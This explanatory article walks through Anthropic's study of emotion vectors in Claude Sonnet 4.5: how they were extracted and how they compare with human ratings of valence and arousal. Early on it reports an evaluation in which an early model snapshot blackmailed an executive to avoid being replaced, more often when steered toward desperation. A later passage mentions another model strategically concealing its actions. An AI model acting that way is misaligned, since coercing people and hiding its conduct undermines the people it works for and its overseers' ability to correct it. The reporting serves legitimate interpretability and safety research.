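# Human-like structure in Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of emotion

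## What did Anthropic report, and what do its terms mean?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), a study of how its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The researchers reported that Sonnet 4.5 contains "emotion vectors", which are patterns in its internal numbers, one for each of 171 emotion words, that tend to grow stronger when the text involves that emotion. Vectors for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety or sadness and grief, resemble each other. The vectors differ from one another mainly along two axes that approximate pleasantness and intensity, which are also the main axes psychologists usually find when people judge emotions.

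The vectors also affect what the model does. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails reveal that another AI system is about to replace the assistant, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. An early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers artificially strengthened the "desperate" vector and fell to zero when they strengthened the "calm" vector. Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" for emotion-like behaviour driven by internal emotion concepts.

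That term does not imply that the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues note that "emotion" in humans can refer to several things: the concept, the outward behaviour, the brain state, bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat, and the subjective experience. Their evidence concerns the concept and its effect on behaviour, and they leave open whether the model has any experience. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a later philosophical paper, makes the same distinction, describing the strongest current evidence as concerning "emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions".

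The researchers also do not claim that emotions have a special status inside the model. They expect that similar methods would extract many other concepts, and that a model trained on human text also represents hunger, fatigue and physical discomfort. They chose emotions because AI assistants routinely express enthusiasm, concern or frustration, but seldom mention being hungry outside role-play. They do not find the human-like arrangement of the vectors especially surprising, and present it as a sanity check on their method. The existence of the resemblance is therefore less contentious than what produces it and how much it shows.

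### Activations and directions

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. A layer can also bring in information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, so the numbers at the end of a sentence can reflect how the sentence began. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token, selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

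An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for a piece of text at a given layer. The list defines a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a particular combination of increases and decreases in those numbers, just as "north-east" on a map is a combination of north and east.

A simplified example shows how a direction can represent a concept. Suppose each activation had only three numbers, and the average activation was (5, 1, 2) for stories about joy and (3, 2, 2) for stories about all emotions together. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a "joy vector" of (2, −1, 0). We can then measure how much joy a new text involves by multiplying its activation by this vector entry by entry and adding the results. A text with activation (6, 0, 2) scores 12, while one with activation (2, 3, 2) scores 1. Stanford's Luo Lab compares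 the real patterns to rulers in *How Emotions Affect LLMs* because they can be used to measure emotion in this way.

The researchers can also add the same vector to the model's activations while it is running and observe how the output changes. This technique, called steering, produced the blackmail figures above. In the example, adding (2, −1, 0) to the second text's activation moves it to (4, 2, 2), which scores 6.

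Subtracting averages always yields a vector, even from two random sets of text, so a direction obtained this way may not represent anything. Whether it can be called a representation of joy depends on further tests of whether it responds to joyful passages that weren't used to construct it, and whether steering with it makes the output more joyful. Earlier researchers had found directions for other properties, such as positive and negative sentiment and the tendency to refuse requests, so the approach was well established by 2026.

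Luo Lab describes activations as intermediate numbers because they lie between the input text and the output text. The term does not refer to a single layer where the emotions reside. Sofroniew and colleagues computed emotion vectors at each layer. They show most of their results from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, because they have evidence that layers around that depth represent the emotion relevant to the upcoming words. For other experiments, such as those on the model's preferences between tasks, they used a range of middle layers. Across 14 layers spaced evenly through the central part of the model, the pattern of similarities among emotions stayed fairly stable, particularly from the early-middle layers onward.

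### Pretraining, post-training and the Assistant

Developers build a model like Claude in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of mostly human-written text, including fiction, news, forums and conversations. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it has not yet been trained to answer questions helpfully. Post-training turns it into an assistant.

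In the first stage, tracking the emotions of writers and characters helps a model predict the words that follow. A frustrated customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a novel makes different choices from a calm one.

In the second stage, the model learns to play a character called "the Assistant", whose name in Anthropic's models is Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues treat the model as writing this character, almost as a novelist would. Developers specify that the character should be helpful and honest, but they cannot specify how it should behave in every situation, and the model may fill the gaps with what it learned about people in pretraining. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions end up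 affecting the performance.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea at length in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them. Lindsey and Olah also worked on the emotion study, so the two works are better read as parts of one research programme than as independent support for each other. The idea can still be tested. If emotion vectors belong to general machinery for modelling characters, they should respond to the emotions of users and fictional people as well as to those of the Assistant, and in Sonnet 4.5 they do.

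### Valence, arousal and the circumplex

The comparison with human emotion relies mainly on two terms from psychology. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. The two can vary separately. Joy at a wedding and contentment in an armchair are both pleasant, but only the joy is high in arousal.

Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, proposed that emotion words fall around a circle, with valence as the horizontal axis and arousal as the vertical one. Psychologists now call this arrangement the affective circumplex. Positions work like compass bearings, except that the count starts at pleasure on the right (0°) and runs anticlockwise through high arousal at the top (90°). Anyone can place an emotion roughly by asking whether it is pleasant and whether it is activated. Here are four words from Anthropic's list, placed by hand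 and set beside Russell's measurements:

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Place on Russell's circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | Pleasant | High | Upper right, at 48.6° |
| Content | Pleasant | Low | Lower right, near "serene" at 328.6° |
| Gloomy | Unpleasant | Low | Lower left, near "sad" at 207.5° |
| Terrified | Unpleasant | High | Upper left; Russell did not test this word, but "afraid" lies there |

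In Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016), Russell recalls sketching the circle on an office chalkboard as an undergraduate research assistant, from intuition alone. When his paper appeared, most psychologists who analysed people's reports of their moods had concluded that sadness, anxiety, anger and the like were six to twelve independent dimensions.

Russell tested the alternative on 28 emotion words. First, 36 students sorted the words into eight categories, such as excitement and misery, and arranged the categories around a circle so that opposites faced each other. Ten produced exactly the predicted order. Another 34 students, who had never taken a psychology course, sorted the words into piles by similarity, and a statistical procedure turned the piles into a map without assuming a circle. Russell made a third map from ratings of each word's pleasantness and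 arousal. The three maps nearly coincided, with each accounting for 94 or 95% of the variation in the others.

All three of these tests asked people what they know about emotion words. Russell himself described the result as a mental map that people consult when they interpret one another. In a fourth test, the only one about feelings, 343 students rated how well a long list of adjectives described their own mood that day. The 28 words again formed a rough circle, although the two main axes accounted for only 45.8% of the variation in the answers. The difference between knowledge and feelings matters for Claude because a model trained on text could reproduce the map of what people know about emotions whether or not it has anything resembling moods.

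The map is also coarse. "Afraid" and "angry" are close together on it because both are unpleasant and activated, yet frightened and angry people tend to act quite differently. Russell knew of other dimensions but thought they described an emotion's causes and consequences rather than the emotion itself. Other psychologists reject the idea of starting with a few dimensions.

### Cosine similarity and principal components

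Comparing a psychologist's circle with vectors inside a model requires a measure of how alike two vectors are. Cosine similarity is the usual choice. For two vectors a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The value runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite).

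Suppose, for example, that Ana scores comedies 2 points above her usual mark and horror films 1 point below it, which gives the vector (2, −1). Ben, at (4, −2), has stronger opinions but the same taste, so his cosine similarity with Ana is 1. Cara, at (−2, 1), has the opposite taste, so her similarity with Ana is −1. Dan, at (1, 2), likes both genres but prefers horror. Multiplying Ana's scores by his and adding the results gives 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0, so their similarity is 0 and their tastes count as unrelated.

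Sofroniew and colleagues measure each emotion vector from the average over all the emotions. When they report a negative cosine similarity between joy and sadness, they mean that the two vectors differ from that average in opposing directions.

Cosine similarity compares two vectors at a time. To find the main ways the vectors in a large set differ, researchers compute the set's principal components. For example, a tailor might record the height, arm length, leg length, chest and waist of several hundred customers. Most of these measurements rise and fall together, so the customers differ most in overall size, which is the first principal component. Once size is accounted for, the largest remaining difference might be how slim or stout they are, which would be the second.

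The calculation doesn't name the axes, so the researchers had to look at which words fell towards each end. On the first component, words such as joy and contentment were towards one end, and fear, sadness and anger were towards the other. The researchers interpreted this axis as valence, then checked that interpretation against human ratings.

### The number 171

According to Anthropic, the team compiled a list of 171 emotion words and then computed a vector for each, so a list of 50 words would have given 50 vectors. News coverage featured the number prominently. Çelebi (2026), in *Anthropic maps 171 emotion-like concepts inside Claude*, wrote that the model "contains 171 internal representations", which could wrongly suggest that the researchers arrived at the number by counting representations inside the model.

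This is clear from the list, which has separate entries for "mad", "angry", "irate", "furious" and "enraged", and includes "sleepy", "lazy" and "stuck", which many people would hesitate to call emotions. We can't infer from the number how many emotions the model distinguishes, if that question has an answer.

The choice of words does affect the arrangement, however. Principal components describe how the members of a set differ, so a list with hardly any calm or sleepy words would show less variation in arousal.

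## How were the emotion vectors extracted?

As in the joy example above, the researchers subtract one average activation from another. Most of the effort goes into ensuring that the differences come from emotion and not from something else in the stories. Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their code or stories, but they published the word list, topics and prompts, which let others rebuild most of the procedure.

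### Writing the stories

The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories, each about a paragraph long, in which a character experiences one of the 171 emotions. Each story also had one of 100 topics, such as "A neighbor wants to install a fence" or "A tenant receives an eviction notice". The model wrote 12 stories for every combination of topic and emotion, for a total of 205,200 stories, or 1,200 per emotion.

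Using the same topics for every emotion matters because topics also affect the activations. If most of the sad stories were about evictions and most of the joyful ones about weddings, the difference between their average activations would partly reflect the difference between evictions and weddings. When every topic appears equally often under every emotion, its average contribution cancels out, though imperfectly, because the emotion also changes what happens in the story. A calm tenant and a desperate tenant do different things after opening the same eviction letter, and those events affect the averages too.

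The researchers also forbade the model to use the emotion word or any direct synonym. The stories had to convey the emotion through actions, physical sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. In one "desperate" story, a man whose rent check has bounced carries his gaming console to a pawn shop, chewing the inside of his cheek until he tastes blood. In a "calm" one, a man learns his surprise party has been cancelled and decides this is fine, because he has three reports to write.

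Without this rule, the "desperate" vector might have mostly reflected the presence of the word "desperate". But the rule doesn't remove every verbal clue. For example, one "happy" story describes a laugh as "surprised and delighted". A later section discusses how much such wording contributes.

### From stories to vectors

The researchers then ran the stories through Sonnet 4.5 and recorded the residual stream at each layer. For each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

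Next they averaged over all the stories for an emotion and subtracted the mean over all 171 emotions. This removes what the stories have in common, such as being short English fiction about someone with a problem. Because the comparison is with the average emotional story, the "joyful" vector may not capture how joyful stories differ from unemotional text.

The resulting vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team generated emotionally neutral dialogues between a person and an AI assistant on topics such as programming, factual questions and office work. The prompt prohibited any expression of emotion, including pleasantries such as "Great question!", so differences in activations between these dialogues shouldn't be due to emotion. The researchers computed the principal components of these activations, kept the top ones that together explain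 50% of the variance, and removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along them.

For a single layer, the whole calculation is:

a(s) = the average activation of story s from token 50 to its last token

m(e) = the average of a(s) over the 1,200 stories for emotion e

d(e) = m(e) − the average of m over all 171 emotions

v(e) = d(e) − Σₖ (d(e) · pₖ) pₖ

The neutral components p₁, p₂ and so on each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The product d(e) · pₖ measures how far d(e) extends along pₖ, and subtracting that amount of pₖ leaves a vector with no extent in that direction. The result, v(e), is the emotion vector. The last line adapts the formula in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the extraction on two small models that anyone can download.

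### A worked example

Suppose there were only three emotions, each activation had only three numbers, and the activations for neutral dialogues differed from each other only in the third number. The average of the three mean activations below is (3, 3, 2).

| Emotion | Mean activation | After subtracting the average | After removing the neutral direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joyful | (5, 2, 4) | (2, −1, 2) | (2, −1, 0) |
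| Sad | (1, 2, 1) | (−2, −1, −1) | (−2, −1, 0) |
| Angry | (3, 5, 1) | (0, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) |

The cosine similarity between the final joyful and sad vectors is

(2 × (−2) + (−1) × (−1)) / (√5 × √5) = −3/5 = −0.6

Before the subtraction, the mean activations for joyful and sad had a cosine similarity of 0.79, mostly because they share a large common part. After the researchers subtracted that part, the vectors for the two emotions were opposed.

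This raises a suspicion about negative cosines in general, because subtracting the average makes some of them inevitable. After the subtraction the vectors add up to zero, so they cannot all point the same way. If there are n vectors of equal length L, the squared length of their sum is

0 = nL² + n(n − 1)L² × (average cosine)

which gives an average cosine of −1/(n − 1). For three emotions that is −0.5. The final vectors in the example have nearly equal lengths, and their cosines (−0.6, −0.45 and −0.45) do average about −0.5. A joyful–sad cosine of −0.6 is therefore barely more negative than arithmetic alone would produce. With 171 emotions the automatic average is −1/170, or about −0.006, which is negligible. When Sofroniew and colleagues' joy and sadness vectors come out clearly opposed, the subtraction alone doesn't explain it.

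The neutral step can remove information about an emotion along with unrelated variation. In the example, joyful stories differed from the others in the third number, and removing that number discards the difference whether or not it had anything to do with joy. In practice the effect of this loss seems to have been small. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the step smoothed out some of the fluctuation from token to token, and that their qualitative findings held without it.

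*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports that the neutral step removed 18% of the variance in the emotion vectors of Google's Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell regenerated the full set of stories with Sonnet 4.5, along with 500 neutral dialogues, and had Gemma read them. Anthropic did not publish its neutral dialogues or a corresponding figure for Sonnet 4.5.

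### Do the vectors respond to the right things?

The researchers still needed evidence that these vectors track emotion. They first read ten random stories for each of thirty emotions to confirm that the intended emotion was there, but they do not report how many passed. Hollowell did the same with the regenerated stories and found that 298 of 300 clearly depicted their emotion and none used the forbidden word. In one of the two failures, a character who should have been perplexed came across as guilty. Hollowell was the only person who coded the stories, but with a 99% pass rate, another coder could disagree about many of them before the labels became a serious problem.

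The team then looked at where in the stories each vector was most active. Activity was mostly concentrated in passages that express the emotion or allow a reader to infer it. In a large collection of documents and chat logs that were not used to extract the vectors, the passages that activated a vector most strongly also illustrated the matching emotion.

Hollowell's work on Gemma suggests interpreting this result by passage rather than by word. For about half of the 171 vectors, the most active token in a similar collection was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". The same was true of about two-thirds of randomly chosen directions, so the emotion vectors pick out meaningful words more often than chance. But a combustion engine patent was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". Nobody has published the same count of top tokens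 for Sonnet 4.5.

#### Promoted tokens

Another check skips the input text altogether. A language model ends with a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, that converts the final activation into a score for every possible next token. Multiplying an emotion vector by this table shows which tokens the vector would directly make more or less likely. Sofroniew and colleagues list the top and bottom five for twelve emotions. These are some of them, including fragments of words:

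| Vector | Makes more likely | Makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | desperate, urgent, bankrupt | pleased, amusing, enjoyed |
| Guilty | guilt, conscience, shame | interrupted, calm, surprisingly |
| Sad | mour, grief, tears | excited, excitement, ! |
| Calm | leis, relax, thought | desperate, godd, fric |

This evidence is stronger than it may look because the instructions prohibited the word "guilty" in the guilty stories. The vector computed from those stories still promotes "guilt" and "guilty", as well as "conscience", so the model must have connected the characters' behaviour with the name of the emotion. The match is looser for some emotions. For example, the top five tokens for "calm" include "amusing" but neither "calm" nor "peaceful".

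#### Twelve everyday scenarios

The researchers also wrote twelve messages from imaginary users, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In one, the user's daughter has just taken her first steps. In another, someone is trying to break into the user's apartment and the user's phone is almost dead. They measured the cosine similarity between each vector and the model's activation at the colon after the word "Assistant", immediately before the model replies. The similarity was generally noticeably higher for the matching vector than for the others, as with "happy" for the first steps and "afraid" for the break-in.

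All twelve messages also activated the "loving" vector, including the one about a coworker who stole credit for a project. The researchers think this reflects the model's tendency to prepare a sympathetic reply. If so, a measurement at that colon reflects both the user's situation and the upcoming reply.

The messages contain some emotional wording. The user who forgot a birthday adds "I feel terrible", and the one who watched an inspiring documentary asks how to channel "this motivation". The team therefore ran a further test in which only a number changed, such as the dose of a painkiller.

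Hollowell tried the twelve scenarios on Gemma, and at first the matching emotion vector was not the most active in any of them. Some vectors had high readings on every scenario. After correcting for each vector's typical level, Hollowell found the right emotion among the top 15 of 171 in all twelve cases, but chose that correction only after the strict test had failed and so doesn't count this as a finding. Hollowell also measured at the end of the user's message, where readings predict the reply less well even in Sonnet 4.5. The result is only weak evidence against Anthropic's, but it means a raw score on an emotion vector is hard to interpret without knowing that vector's typical level.

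#### Leftovers from the stories

A vector made from stories might encode their plots as well as their emotions. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model "What just happened?" while steering with each of the twelve vectors. If the "desperate" vector encoded details such as pawn shops and bounced checks, the model might have described them. Instead, it answered in varying words that the conversation had just begun and it had no context. Its tone sometimes changed. For example, it used exclamation marks when steered with the "happy" vector.

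Together, the checks are good evidence that the vectors represent broad emotion concepts, but weaker evidence that they capture fine distinctions. The published tokens and scenarios cover twelve emotions that are mostly easy to tell apart, and they don't show that the "irate" vector responds to different text from the "furious" one.

### Limitations of the method

Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses, which Hollowell quotes and largely inherits. One is that the method assumes each emotion corresponds to a single direction. A mixed emotion, such as a parent's pride and sadness when a child leaves home, may not fit one vector well. A vector also doesn't specify who feels the emotion or toward whom, so fear of a dog and fear for a dog could look the same. The model might store such details in combinations of directions, or in information about earlier tokens that its attention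 mechanism looks up when needed. The method would miss both, because it produces one vector per emotion word by averaging the residual stream.

The stories are another weakness. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that vectors obtained this way "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion", and their published sample of sixty randomly selected stories covering twelve emotions supports this. In three of the five "angry" stories, the character smashes something or tears it up. In four of the sixty stories, spread across "desperate", "nervous" and "guilty", characters wipe their sweaty hands on their jeans.

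Stock gestures like these could make two vectors more similar than the concepts they represent, because the prompt asked for physical sensations and the writer had a limited range of them. There are signs of this in Gemma. Hollowell took sixteen vectors for fear-related words and collected the twenty passages that activated each one most. Activation in these 320 passages peaked at only 72 distinct places, and Hollowell concluded that, at their highest activations, the sixteen vectors behave like a single detector for racing hearts.

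Averaging over 1,200 stories adds to the problem because it removes any variation within an emotion. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that such variation is the norm in humans, with the same emotion producing different patterns of activation in different people and contexts. Even if Sonnet 4.5 represented cold resentment and a shouting match quite differently, the method would produce a single "angry" vector somewhere between them.

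Van der Ben and colleagues tested how much the choice of stories matters by having each of their two models read stories written by both. The main axis matched human ratings of valence about equally well with either set of stories. The second axis was more sensitive to the choice, as its correlation with human ratings of arousal reached 0.45 on one set and no more than 0.21 on the other, for the same models and the same 171 words. They used only nine stories per emotion, so results from Anthropic's much larger set may be more stable, but the difference suggests treating findings about arousal with more caution than findings about valence.

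Sofroniew and colleagues made a partial check by computing a second set of vectors from dialogues in which each speaker had an assigned emotion. On the twelve scenarios, one set accounted for about 66% of the variation in the other on average, but agreement was much weaker for "calm" and "loving". Sonnet 4.5 wrote those dialogues too, so experiments on other models can better address the objection that Claude both wrote and read the material.

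A more basic question is what the vectors represent. Sofroniew and colleagues say they cannot be certain that the vectors "capture all or only the emotion concepts we intend". *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the model may represent situations in rich detail, and that the emotion vectors may be projections of that detail onto human emotional axes. Desperate stories, for instance, often involve people running out of money, time or options. A vector for "having no good options left" would therefore pass most of the checks above, including the promotion of "urgent" and "bankrupt".

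Peiris proposes telling the two apart by checking the emotion vectors during episodes in which a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, strategically concealed what it was doing. Anthropic has studied some of these episodes with a tool that finds patterns in activations without starting from a list of emotions. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while those patterns were strongly active, the structure that matters in these episodes would lie outside the emotion vectors.

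### Is "sleepy" an emotion?

Sofroniew and colleagues give fatigue as an example of a concept that isn't an emotion, yet their list of emotion words includes "sleepy", "tired", "weary", "worn out" and "sluggish". It also includes words that look more like character traits or attitudes, such as "stubborn", "greedy" and "skeptical". They extracted a vector for each word in the same way and call all of them emotion vectors.

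The method works well on such words. For each vector in Gemma, Hollowell measured the gap between its activity on its own stories and its activity on ordinary text, in units of how much its activity varied across the ordinary text. "Sleepy" and "lazy" had some of the largest gaps, at about 3.8 units. "Unhappy" and "upset", which are clearly emotions, had some of the smallest, at less than 1.2. Hollowell suggests that general expressions of distress are harder to pick out because they are common in ordinary text.

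A clean vector therefore shows that the model can recognise what a word describes, but not that the word describes an emotion. Whoever compiled the list decided which words counted as emotions. "Emotion vector" is best read as shorthand for a vector computed from stories about a word on Anthropic's list. For a few dozen of those words, "state of mind or body" would be a more accurate label than "emotion".

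## How closely does the arrangement match human judgments?

The extraction method produced 171 vectors without using any information about how the emotions relate to one another. It did not require "afraid" to end up near "scared", or pleasant emotions to be separated from unpleasant ones, so the arrangement could have been quite unlike the human one. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the two by eye, looking at which emotions lie close together, and by comparing the main axes with ratings that psychologists collected in the 1970s.

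### Neighbours and families

The 171 vectors form 14,535 pairs to compare, and these follow the pattern described earlier. Joy and excitement have similar vectors, as do fear and anxiety, while joy and sadness have opposed ones.

To look for larger groups, the researchers used k-means clustering, which sorts vectors into a preset number of groups, k. The procedure starts with k centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

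The groups depend on the choice of k. For example, suppose we group five people aged 4, 6, 30, 33 and 70 by age. With k = 2, the tightest grouping puts the two children with the people in their thirties and leaves the 70-year-old alone. With k = 3, the children get their own group, and with k = 4, the 30-year-old and the 33-year-old are also in separate groups. We can't tell from these results how many age groups there really are.

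Sofroniew and colleagues tried several values of k and reported the groups for k = 10, which they found easy to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the names:

| Family | Words | Some members |
|---|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy | 20 | happy, ecstatic, thrilled, optimistic |
| Peaceful Contentment | 9 | calm, serene, safe, patient |
| Compassionate Gratitude | 15 | loving, thankful, hopeful, relieved |
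| Competitive Pride | 9 | proud, triumphant, greedy, vengeful |
| Playful Amusement | 2 | amused, playful |
| Depleted Disengagement | 15 | bored, sleepy, depressed, restless |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 3 | paranoid, suspicious, vigilant |
| Hostile Anger | 25 | angry, hateful, irritated, skeptical |
| Fear and Overwhelm | 41 | afraid, panicked, embarrassed, amazed |
| Despair and Shame | 32 | sad, guilty, lonely, nostalgic |

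Most of this is what an English speaker would expect. The vectors separate anger from fear, even though the two lie close together on Russell's circle, so the vectors must encode distinctions beyond valence and arousal.

Some placements are stranger. "Amazed" and "awestruck" are in the same family as "terrified", and "infatuated" is in the same one as "worthless". "Depressed" is grouped with "sleepy" and "lazy" rather than with "sad" and "miserable". The families are supposed to be ordered from most to least pleasant, but "Playful Amusement" comes after a family that includes "spiteful" and "vindictive".

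The stories may partly explain this. In two of the five published "surprised" stories, the character's pulse quickens or heart races, and one of those characters has just learned that her late mother gave up a baby. A vector built from such scenes could easily end up near fear. The grouping procedure could also be responsible, since k-means assigns every word to a group, even when none fits well, and can give different results from different starting points. When Hollowell repeated the clustering on Gemma, about a third of the assignments changed between random starts.

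The researchers judged the ten families against intuition. Their only comparison with human data concerns the two main axes. They did not compare the families with the groups people make when they sort the same words, as Russell's students did with 28 words. That comparison would be useful because it would test the whole pattern of similarities.

### The main axes

The first principal component is the pleasantness axis described earlier. On the second, "enthusiastic" and "outraged" lie towards one end, and "nostalgic" and "fulfilled" towards the other. Enthusiasm is pleasant and outrage is not, but both are intense, so the researchers interpreted the second component as arousal.

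Sofroniew and colleagues are inconsistent about how much of the variation these axes account for. One caption gives 26% for the first component and 15% for the second, but Hollowell noticed that the axis labels on several figures give 27% and 14%. This makes little difference because both pairs add up to 41%.

The first two components together account for 41% of the variance, which is large compared with an even spread. After the researchers subtract the average, the 171 vectors can vary in at most 170 independent directions. If they varied equally in all of them, each component would account for about 0.6% of the variance. The first accounts for over forty times that much, and the second for around twenty-five times. Valence and arousal are therefore large features of the arrangement, even though most of the variation is in other components.

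Sofroniew and colleagues also found that arousal lies along a mix of the second and third components, depending on the layer. This can happen when two components account for similar amounts of variation, because small differences between layers can then rotate these components without much change in the arrangement of the emotions. Similarly, a slight dent in a nearly circular shape can change the direction of its longest axis.

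Measuring arousal by the second component alone can therefore miss some of it. Sofroniew and colleagues do not quantify how arousal is spread across the two components in Claude. In Gemma, combining the two raised the correlation with human arousal ratings from 0.67 to 0.75.

### What the human ratings measure

The human ratings come from a 1977 study by James Russell and the psychologist Albert Mehrabian, three years before Russell proposed the circle. According to Hollowell, 300 respondents rated 151 emotion terms. The ratings cover pleasure (which corresponds to valence), arousal, and dominance (the feeling of being in control rather than controlled).

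Russell and Mehrabian used a type of questionnaire called a semantic differential. People respond to a word or other stimulus by marking a position between two contrasting adjectives, as *A French Translation of the Pleasure Arousal Dominance (PAD) Semantic Differential Scale* explains. Mehrabian and Russell's scale has eighteen such pairs, six for each dimension, according to *Emoji for Food and Beverage Research*. One of the original pleasure items pairs "relaxed" with "bored". Both are low in arousal, so the answer mostly reflects how pleasant the state is.

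*Incorporating Emotions and Personality in Artificial Intelligence Software*, an article on Mehrabian's website, describes the usual procedure. Each participant receives a single emotion term and describes that feeling on the scales. Between 20 and 50 people rate each term independently, and the average of their ratings is the term's score. If the 1977 study worked this way, each of its 300 respondents would have rated only about 10 to 25 of the 151 terms.

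As in the first three of Russell's later tests, these people were reporting what they know about emotion words, not what they were feeling. Someone who is calm can still rate "terrified" as unpleasant and highly aroused. Where Claude's vectors match these scores, they therefore match that knowledge, and a later section considers what follows from this.

#### Why only 45 words?

Only 45 of Anthropic's 171 emotion words have ratings in the 1977 study, since the two lists come from different projects almost fifty years apart. Claude's emotion vectors for the other 126 words, nearly three-quarters of the total, have no human scores to be compared with.

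Larger sets of ratings exist. One by Warriner and colleagues covers 13,915 English words rated by 1,827 US residents, and *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?* uses it to track changes in those two concepts. The NRC Valence, Arousal and Dominance Lexicon has human ratings for about 55,000 terms, according to *Colored tones of emotions*, a study of music and colour. Hollowell found 161 of the 171 words in that lexicon. The sample is therefore small because of the benchmark Sofroniew and colleagues chose, and anyone with access to the vectors could enlarge it.

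### How strong are the correlations?

Across the 45 shared words, positions on the first component correlate with human pleasure ratings at r = 0.81, and positions on the second correlate with human arousal ratings at r = 0.66. A correlation of 1 would mean the points fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a linear fit to the other explains. This share is about two-thirds for valence (0.81² ≈ 0.66) and 44% for arousal (0.66² ≈ 0.44), so a linear fit to the second component leaves more than half of the variation in the human arousal ratings unexplained.

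With only 45 words, both figures are uncertain. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which converts r to a scale on which the errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), which is 1/√42 ≈ 0.154 for 45 words. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.302, on either side. For valence:

z = ½ ln(1.81 / 0.19) ≈ 1.127

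The interval on this scale is 0.825 to 1.429. Converting the ends back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1) gives an interval for r of 0.68 to 0.89. The same steps for arousal give z ≈ 0.793 and an interval for r of 0.45 to 0.80.

The arousal interval is wide, with the second component accounting for a fifth of the variation in the human ratings at the low end and almost two-thirds at the high end. It also overlaps the valence interval, so these 45 words do not firmly establish that Claude's valence axis matches human ratings better than its arousal axis does. If the arousal correlation were still 0.66 on the 161 words in the larger lexicon, its interval would narrow to about 0.56 to 0.74.

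Fisher's calculation assumes that the 45 words are a random sample from a well-behaved distribution. They are not a random sample, and their distribution may not be well behaved. Hollowell points out that the most pleasant words in the published plot form a cluster visibly detached from the rest, which supports a higher correlation.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half the words are pleasant and half unpleasant, and the averages of the two groups are 2 units apart on both the model's axis and the human scale. Within each group the words scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5, and there is no relationship at all between the two measures. The correlation across all the words is still

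1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8

An axis that only separated pleasant words from unpleasant ones could therefore score about as well as Claude's. The real plot is less extreme, and Hollowell describes the detached cluster as in line with the overall trend. But I trust the claim that the first component separates pleasant from unpleasant words more than the claim that it ranks "content" and "joyful" as people do. Separate correlations for the pleasant words and the unpleasant words would help settle the second claim.

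#### Claude's own ratings

The researchers also had Claude rate all 171 words for valence and arousal on a scale from 1 to 7, and compared its answers with the same human scores. Here are both sets of correlations, with intervals from the same calculation:

| Compared with the human ratings | r | r² | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component, with pleasure | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.68 to 0.89 |
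| Second component, with arousal | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.45 to 0.80 |
| Claude's valence ratings, with pleasure | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Claude's arousal ratings, with arousal | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 to 0.94 |

Claude's explicit answers match human judgments better than the main axes of its emotion vectors do, especially for arousal, where the correlations are 0.90 and 0.66 respectively. People disagree about words, so their average ratings contain some noise, which keeps any correlation below 1. But the explicit answers reach 0.90 despite this noise, so it cannot account for most of the shortfall at 0.66.

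A likelier reason is that principal components are not designed to match ratings. They are the directions in which the vectors vary most, so the second component can mix arousal with other differences between the stories. A direction fitted to the human scores would almost certainly correlate better with them, but it would be weaker evidence because the researchers would have created part of the resemblance. The 0.66 correlation is interesting because the components were calculated without using the human ratings.

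When Claude is asked to rate emotion words explicitly, it can use everything it has learned about them, possibly including the published norms, which have been available since 1977. Its answers show that it knows how people rate these words, but not that this knowledge organises the vectors.

#### Do people always produce an arousal axis?

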